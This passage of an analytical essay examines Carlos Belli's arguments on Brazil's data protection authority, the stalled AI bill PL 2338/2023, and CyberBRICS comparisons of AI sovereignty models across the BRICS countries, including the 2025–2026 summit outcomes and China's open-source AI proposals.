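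The ANPD has been slower to produce the general specifications that Belli wants. In late 2024 it published its view of how the LGPD applies to generative AI, including the scraping of websites for training data. This guidance is not legally binding, according to IAPP's *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI*. At about the same time, the authority was consulting the public on AI and data protection, with 15 open-ended questions and no draft regulation, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. That was more than two years after Belli, Gaspar and Curzi complained that companies had no guidance.

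The ANPD's more recent work on AI concerns harmful content as well as training data. In a January 2026 inspection document, ANPD (2026) argued that generative AI calls for closer attention to the LGPD's principles because its output can look real without corresponding to any fact or person. Later that year, the ANPD began monitoring how AI services, apps and app stores prevent intimate images from being shared without consent.

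Bodies other than the ANPD can also enforce vague duties, a point Belli's argument largely leaves out. In March 2022 a court in Rio de Janeiro held that the consumer code required Telegram to publish its privacy policy in Portuguese, a ruling that Belli and colleagues cite in the 2025 study. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* records that in May 2025 federal prosecutors recommended under the LGPD that OpenAI warn ChatGPT's users when an answer contains information that the model generated instead of taking it from a verified source. But a recommendation is not an order, and courts decide one dispute at a time, so neither fully replaces a regulator that writes rules for everyone.

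The ANPD has changed since Belli called it ineffective by design. It originally answered to the president's office and gained formal autonomy in June 2022. In 2025 the government turned it into a full regulatory agency and provided for about 200 specialist posts. Lima and Santello (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, found that it had been more active over the previous two years, citing proceedings against the federal health ministry and the health department of Santa Catarina state.

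The ANPD's workload has also grown. ANPD (2025) reports an increase in petitions and complaints. Two decrees of 20 May 2026 created a duty of care for internet platforms, and the ANPD's draft agenda for 2027–2028 includes working out how far that duty extends. Belli's phrase described the authority reasonably well in its first years, although a new agency in a country short of specialists would probably have been weak even if everyone had wanted it to succeed. The ANPD now looks more overstretched than badly designed, and its effectiveness will depend on whether its staff grows faster than its duties.

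### PL 2338/2023

The second AI bill is far more detailed than the first. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 bans uses of AI that pose an excessive risk, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposes extra duties on high-risk uses, such as those in hiring, health care and policing. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. Companies that train commercial models on copyrighted works would have to disclose which works they used and pay the owners. The ANPD would coordinate supervision, while regulators for sectors such as banking and health would oversee AI in their own fields.

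Belli's published criticism of the bill's flexible terms concerns the 2023 text, which predates the Senate's vote by more than a year. The Senate text partly addresses this criticism by specifying who would write the detailed rules. But it gives the coordinating role to the ANPD, the authority whose record had worried him. The ANPD had been asking for that role since July 2023.

Belli's general advice suggests that the ANPD's budget matters at least as much as the bill's wording. In *Good and Bad Practices in AI Regulation*, an undated set of slides for the Council of Europe, he tells governments to use the laws they already have, give regulators appropriate resources and "avoid ineffective regulation and regulators". Congress sometimes proposes new rules instead of relying on existing law. In 2026 a committee of the Chamber approved PL 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to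 the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. The bill would add little for personal data, since the ANPD had already claimed authority over ChatGPT under the LGPD in 2023.

In December 2025 the federal government sent Congress a complementary bill on supervision. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies, so a supervision system proposed by the Senate alone could have been challenged in court.

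The main bill has made little progress since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he reached an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

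In November the press still described the AI framework as under debate. In early December the Chamber passed a separate bill on large technology companies, which covers competition in digital markets. Vilanova (2026) explains in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that the bill would stop large platforms from favouring their own products and now goes to the Senate.

Brazil does have some AI rules in the meantime. Startupi reports in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) that companies had to adapt immediately to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 elections. The court writes detailed rules for elections and enforces them itself, which is close to the combination that Belli finds missing in data protection.

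### Too weak or too strict

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of several dozen civil society and academic groups, has defended PL 2338/2023, though it campaigned against an earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, in 2021, partly over its liability rules. The coalition thinks a law with enforceable rights is worth having even if the Senate weakened parts of it. The way courts and prosecutors have used the LGPD supports this view, because they can apply a statutory right even when the regulator is passive. Belli would probably accept that, but he could reply that most people harmed by an AI system never learn of it, and so never bring a case.

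Industry has mostly worried that the bill is too strict. The National Confederation of Industry, which also had a seat in the 2021 working group on legislation, pressed the Senate in 2024 for more time and a lighter text, arguing that the bill would burden ordinary industrial uses of AI and hold back innovation. But according to Startupi's *Regulação de IA não assusta empresas* (2026), executives of large firms are keeping their investment plans despite new AI legislation, and some think clear rules would help them use AI on a larger scale.

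Belli's fear that the law will have too little effect and the confederation's fear that it will cost too much could both come true. If the ANPD cannot specify the duties or check who meets them, careful companies will pay lawyers to guess what the law requires, and others will ignore it at little risk. Small Brazilian developers would probably suffer most, since they can least afford the lawyers and have to compete with foreign companies that the ANPD finds harder to supervise. Industry therefore has its own reasons to want what Belli wants, a regulator with enough staff to write clear rules and apply them to everyone.

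## Comparing AI policy across the BRICS countries and the Global Majority

Belli uses the CyberBRICS project to compare how governments respond to weak enforcement and dependence on foreign technology, which are common problems in large developing economies. In the project, researchers who know each country study one topic at a time within a common framework. Belli (2024) explains in *BRICS countries and AI sovereignty* that the project began with cybersecurity, then covered data governance, digital transformation and digital sovereignty before AI.

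For AI, the common framework consists of Belli's eight enablers and the question of how AI systems and digital public infrastructure can support each other. Aifang Ma wrote the study on China, Vipra the one on India, Ignatov and Kerimi the one on Russia, and Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze the one on South Africa. In the study on Brazil, Johansson Neto and colleagues analyze the AI plan's budget.

A fixed list makes it harder for an author to write only about what a government does well. But the list has no scores or thresholds, so it is hard to tell whether good cybersecurity in one study would count as good in another. The authors also write from different perspectives. When they spoke at a webinar in February 2025, Ignatov worked at an academy under the Russian president and Musoni at ECDPM, a European think tank, according to CyberBRICS's *AI Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries* (2025). Ignatov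 and Kerimi's study is still not flattering, since they call Russia's approach "securitized".

### Data protection laws that resemble each other

Belli's case that the BRICS countries have something in common began with data protection. In *Data protection in the BRICS countries* (2023), Belli and Danilo Doneda, a lawyer who helped draft the LGPD, argued that the members' laws were converging, although no treaty required it. They saw this convergence as a route to "legal interoperability", which means that countries' rules are compatible without being identical. A company that complies with one country's law then needs few changes to comply with another's, and personal data can cross the border without losing protection.

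One shared rule lets people find out what personal data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa had laws with this right when the article came out, and India passed one in August 2023. The laws differ on where companies may keep the data. Since 2015, Russia has required them to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia. China has a similar rule for operators of critical infrastructure and for companies that handle very large amounts of personal data. Brazil has no general rule of this kind and allows transfers abroad under certain conditions, such as standard contracts.

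The laws are most alike in what a person can demand from a company and differ most on moving data across borders, which interoperability is supposed to make easier. Similar wording can also hide differences in who enforces the law and who is exempt from it. In China the main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet, and India's law lets the government exempt its own agencies.

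### Five national models

In the 2025 paper on the BRICS, Belli gives each of the first five members a model of AI sovereignty.

Brazil's model focuses on development. Its main policy, the 2024 AI plan, is a spending programme rather than a law. It funds research infrastructure, computing and training, and uses government purchasing to create demand for new products. Belli has reservations about the plan's financing and about whether Brazilian institutions can coordinate it and enforce the rules that go with it. He raised a more specific concern, the lack of meaningful connectivity, at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. According to Digital Watch's *WS #43 States and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Renata Mielli of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee replied that Brazil would invest R$23 billion in digital infrastructure and AI over four years. If Mielli meant the AI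 plan, which has the same budget, her reply did not answer his objection, because the plan has no structural funding for connectivity.

Russia puts security first in its AI policy. The state ties AI to defence and control over information, directs public money to companies and institutes that serve the national interest, and restricts data flows, for example through its 2015 data storage rule. Following Ignatov and Kerimi, Belli warns that this may hold back civilian innovation and foreign collaboration, which sanctions have already reduced. He adds that rules on liability and consumer protection may be underdeveloped because security law takes precedence.

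AI shows promise for India's development, but the country's rules are fragmented. The government uses AI in agriculture, health and disaster management, and has built large public systems for identity and payments. Vipra's study found that ministries and regulations overlap. Belli adds that India still lacks a settled framework for protecting rights and depends on foreign computing power. He recommends clearer mandates, enforceable AI rules, and government contracts that require suppliers to provide models that others can audit and connect to their own systems.

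Belli, drawing on Ma's account of restrictive and facilitative regulation, describes China's approach as a dual-track strategy. On the restrictive side, since 2022 companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. On the facilitative side, the state funds research, AI pilot zones and national computing hubs. Belli says political and social stability are priorities behind the controls, and he credits the strategy with reducing China's dependence on foreign companies.

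South Africa's approach to AI combines protecting rights with supporting innovation. Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze trace this approach to the constitution's protection of dignity, equality and freedom. The Protection of Personal Information Act puts these principles into practice, while open data and partnerships with companies are meant to help local developers.

Belli names no weakness for China or South Africa. The paper appeared in a Chinese journal, and Belli presented it at the World Internet Conference, which China hosts every year, so its account of China calls for some caution. Tact toward China cannot fully explain the omissions, because the paper names no weakness for South Africa either. Belli's own list of enablers suggests a weakness for each country. Chinese chip-makers still rely on foreign equipment to make the most advanced chips, and South Africa had years of scheduled power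 cuts, which were worst in 2023.

### Digital public infrastructure in India and Brazil

Several of these models rely on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments or data exchange that a public body runs or governs. Private companies can build services on these systems. Belli presents such infrastructure as a foundation for innovation and a means of governing AI in *How are BRICS countries building AI sovereignty?* (2025). CyberBRICS also published a comparison of India and Brazil by Sengupta, Barbosa and Samdub.

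India has the larger set of systems. Aadhaar gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. UPI moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, whichever payment app the customer uses. DEPA is designed to let people share records, such as bank statements, with a company of their choice by giving consent through an intermediary.

Brazil's best-known example is Pix, an instant payment system that the central bank launched in November 2020. The central bank runs it and sets the rules, large banks must take part, and individuals mostly pay nothing. In June 2020, the central bank had suspended WhatsApp's new payment service about a week after its launch, and it approved the service only in 2021, when Pix was already established. WhatsApp therefore entered a market whose basic rules a public body had written. This is close to the reverse of the "private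 sovereignty" that Belli describes, where the company designs the system and everyone else adapts to it.

Although India's payment system, UPI, is public, most payments on it go through two foreign-controlled apps, Google Pay and Walmart-controlled PhonePe. India can set conditions for both and replace either without rebuilding the system, which gives it a good deal of what Belli calls agency, but Indian companies do not lead the market.

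Such systems are attractive for AI policy because they let a state decide the terms on which developers reach users and data. They can also make surveillance easier, since one identity number lets officials link records from many places. Vipra's study treats the spread of surveillance technologies in India as part of the same expansion.

### The UN forum coalition and its reports

Belli extends this work beyond the BRICS through the Data and AI Governance Coalition, one of the Internet Governance Forum's "dynamic coalitions", which are open to anyone interested in their subject. Many contributors come from the "Global Majority", the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most of the world's people live.

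The coalition's main report is *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, which Belli edited with Walter Gaspar. They presented it at the forum's meeting in Kyoto in October 2023, and Springer published it as a book in 2025. Its separately authored chapters include Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze's study of South Africa and Belli's paper on Brazil's eight enablers. On transparency, Belli recommends in his chapter, as he usually does, that a regulator or standards body spell out what general duties require. On accountability, his later advice that governments buy only auditable AI models is more practical, because a ministry can put that condition in a contract without waiting for a new law.

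The report's subtitle calls it an "official outcome" of the coalition, which may suggest more authority than it has. The forum is for discussion and cannot bind anyone, and governments did not negotiate the text. The report's influence depends on whether officials read it and find it useful. Belli has better access to officials than most editors of academic books, at least in Brazil.

### What the BRICS leaders agreed in 2025

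Brazil held the BRICS presidency in 2025. CyberBRICS organised its February webinar with the Brazilian foreign ministry. In July, BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro and adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, fair access to AI technology and computing power, open-source collaboration, and common technical standards. They also opposed monopolistic practices and expressed concern about biased algorithms, misinformation and exploitative data extraction. The presidency's website, BRICS Brasil, emphasised each country's freedom to set its own regulatory framework while upholding fundamental rights.

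Belli reads the statement as a challenge to an order dominated by rich countries and multinational companies, and calls it a "unique consensus document". He also writes that such statements need critical analysis to see how far they match reality. This second remark is more useful, because the leaders agreed that every member may regulate AI according to its own policies and priorities, so none of them had to change anything at home to sign. The statement is better evidence of what they want from the rest of the world than of a common policy.

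### What the 2026 summit added

Agreement was harder to reach in 2026, when India chaired the group. In May the foreign ministers ended their meeting without a joint statement because they were divided over the war in Iran, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). In August the communications ministers also failed to agree on a joint declaration, so India issued a chair's declaration instead. Lobato (2026) reports in *BRICS avança em cooperação sobre inteligência artificial, conectividade e segurança digital* that India proposed a shared repository of digital public infrastructure at the meeting, with technical materials and models that pilot projects could build on.

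BRICS leaders adopted a joint declaration in New Delhi on 12 September. Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development and supported cooperation on access to AI resources.

China made the more concrete proposals. On 13 September, Xi Jinping offered to support an open-source AI community for the BRICS, including joint work on large language models and training programmes. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists four further proposals, including a shared cloud platform, help with building smart factories and setting standards for them, and mutual recognition of engineers' qualifications. The day before, Xi had invited BRICS members to join the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July 2026. Brazil was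 among the 29 countries that had signed up, according to *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Farinelli, 2026).

The declaration included neither idea. Pixel Magazine's *Xi vende IA open-source aos BRICS enquanto trava os seus próprios modelos* (2026) treats the omission of the new organisation as a diplomatic rebuff, which is plausible because China had founded it two months earlier. The omission of the open-source community means less, since Xi proposed it the day after the leaders adopted their text. China will chair the BRICS in 2027 and can put both on the agenda again.

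The new organisation, which China set up a year after the 2025 statement, also fits awkwardly with it. In the statement, the BRICS leaders warned that a proliferation of governance initiatives could worsen existing asymmetries and erode multilateralism.

### Is the group's diversity an asset?

Belli argues that the legal and political differences among the BRICS countries are "an asset rather than an obstacle". In his view, each member tries out its own approach, and others adapt what succeeds. He expects new members to increase both the variety of laws and the group's bargaining power.

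The argument that the BRICS can serve as a policy laboratory is reasonable. Five countries with different constitutions have tried very different policies, and India's proposed repository would make it easier to copy some of them. But a policy that succeeds in one country may not work in another. Pix depended on a central bank that could force large banks to join, and China's registration of algorithms depends on a regulator with powers that would be unacceptable in Brazil or South Africa. The CyberBRICS studies describe each country's policies, but showing that the laboratory works would require tracking what happens when one member adopts another's policy.

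Belli's best evidence of the BRICS countries' bargaining power is the UN convention on cybercrime. Russia and China proposed it, India backed it, and Brazil and, to a lesser extent, South Africa helped to broker a deal. The UN adopted it by consensus in 2024, although most observers had not taken the idea seriously five years earlier. Belli calls it perhaps one of the group's greatest achievements in digital policy, but concedes that its scope is broad enough to "facilitate surveillance and repression". The group could therefore act together despite its differences, but the convention may make some of its members' citizens less safe.

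### Sovereignty as a means of control

Russia is the most serious problem for Belli's thesis, and his own project documents the problem. Belli writes that governments can co-opt AI sovereignty for "securitisation and control agendas", and cites Ignatov and Kerimi's study as an example. Digital Watch reports that Min Jiang, Belli's co-editor on the digital sovereignty book, made a similar point at the 2024 forum by contrasting Pix and UPI, which Brazil and India built for independence and inclusion, with RuNet, the national internet that Russia built for isolation.

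The word "co-opt" implies that Russia has diverted the idea of sovereignty from its proper purpose. But Belli defines sovereignty only by a country's capacity, so calling Russia's policy a misuse requires a further condition, such as respect for citizens' rights. Belli clearly values those rights, since the 2025 paper mentions the state's duty to protect fundamental rights and provide effective remedies, but he does not make respect for them a condition of sovereignty.

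The BRICS texts do little to fill the gap. In the 2026 declaration, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders commit to human rights and fundamental freedoms while respecting "diversity of national systems". A government can cite that phrase to excuse itself from the commitment. The group also works by consensus, so any member can block stronger wording.

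Belli can reply that CyberBRICS publishes criticism of member governments, including Russia's. He also wants researchers to examine the side effects of sovereignty policies as well as their stated aims. His view that individuals can be digitally sovereign gives citizens a claim against the state. He could add that dependence on American platforms does not protect Russian or Iranian dissidents either.

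These are fair points, but Belli does not explain in his three articles from 2024 and 2025 on AI sovereignty in the BRICS what a citizen should do when the government that controls the AI also controls the courts and the regulator. His usual remedies, such as a better-funded regulator and stronger enforcement, could make matters worse in an authoritarian state. They work in Brazil because judges and prosecutors there can act against the government.

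### Depending on China instead of the United States

China's offer could reduce the BRICS countries' technological dependence or merely shift it toward China. Estrategia & Negocios' *China quiere liderar la IA de los BRICS* (2026) predicts that the proposals will extend China's technological ecosystem across the Global South, with financing from the New Development Bank. Belli has suggested using the same bank to fund cooperative digital sovereignty, so it could finance either outcome.

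The risk depends on which parts of the offer a country takes up. Brazil could keep using a downloaded open Chinese model even if relations with China worsened, but it would have to check the model, because Chinese developers train their systems to avoid or soften some political subjects. The cloud platform and the factory standards carry more risk, because a company that has built its operations around them would find it expensive to leave.

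China may also share less in future. Beijing is tightening control over AI at home while promoting open AI abroad, Pixel Magazine reports, and it could stop later models from reaching other countries. The US government did something similar with Anthropic's models in June, so a country that relied on either power alone would face much the same risk.

India seems to have drawn that conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) describes the Indian government's position as a path between Washington and Beijing. This position also follows most naturally from Belli's work, because a second supplier gives a country more choice only if it can still use the first.

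Belli is open to China's proposal, with conditions. He told the technology site Canaltech that the benefits for Brazil would depend on the terms of the partnership, and that Brazil should help decide how it works (Fischer, 2026, *China quer ampliar IA aberta no BRICS*). Brazil's influence over those terms will depend partly on how easily it can refuse them. It can choose other open models, including American and European ones, but it has much less choice if it also needs foreign chips, cloud services and engineers to run them.
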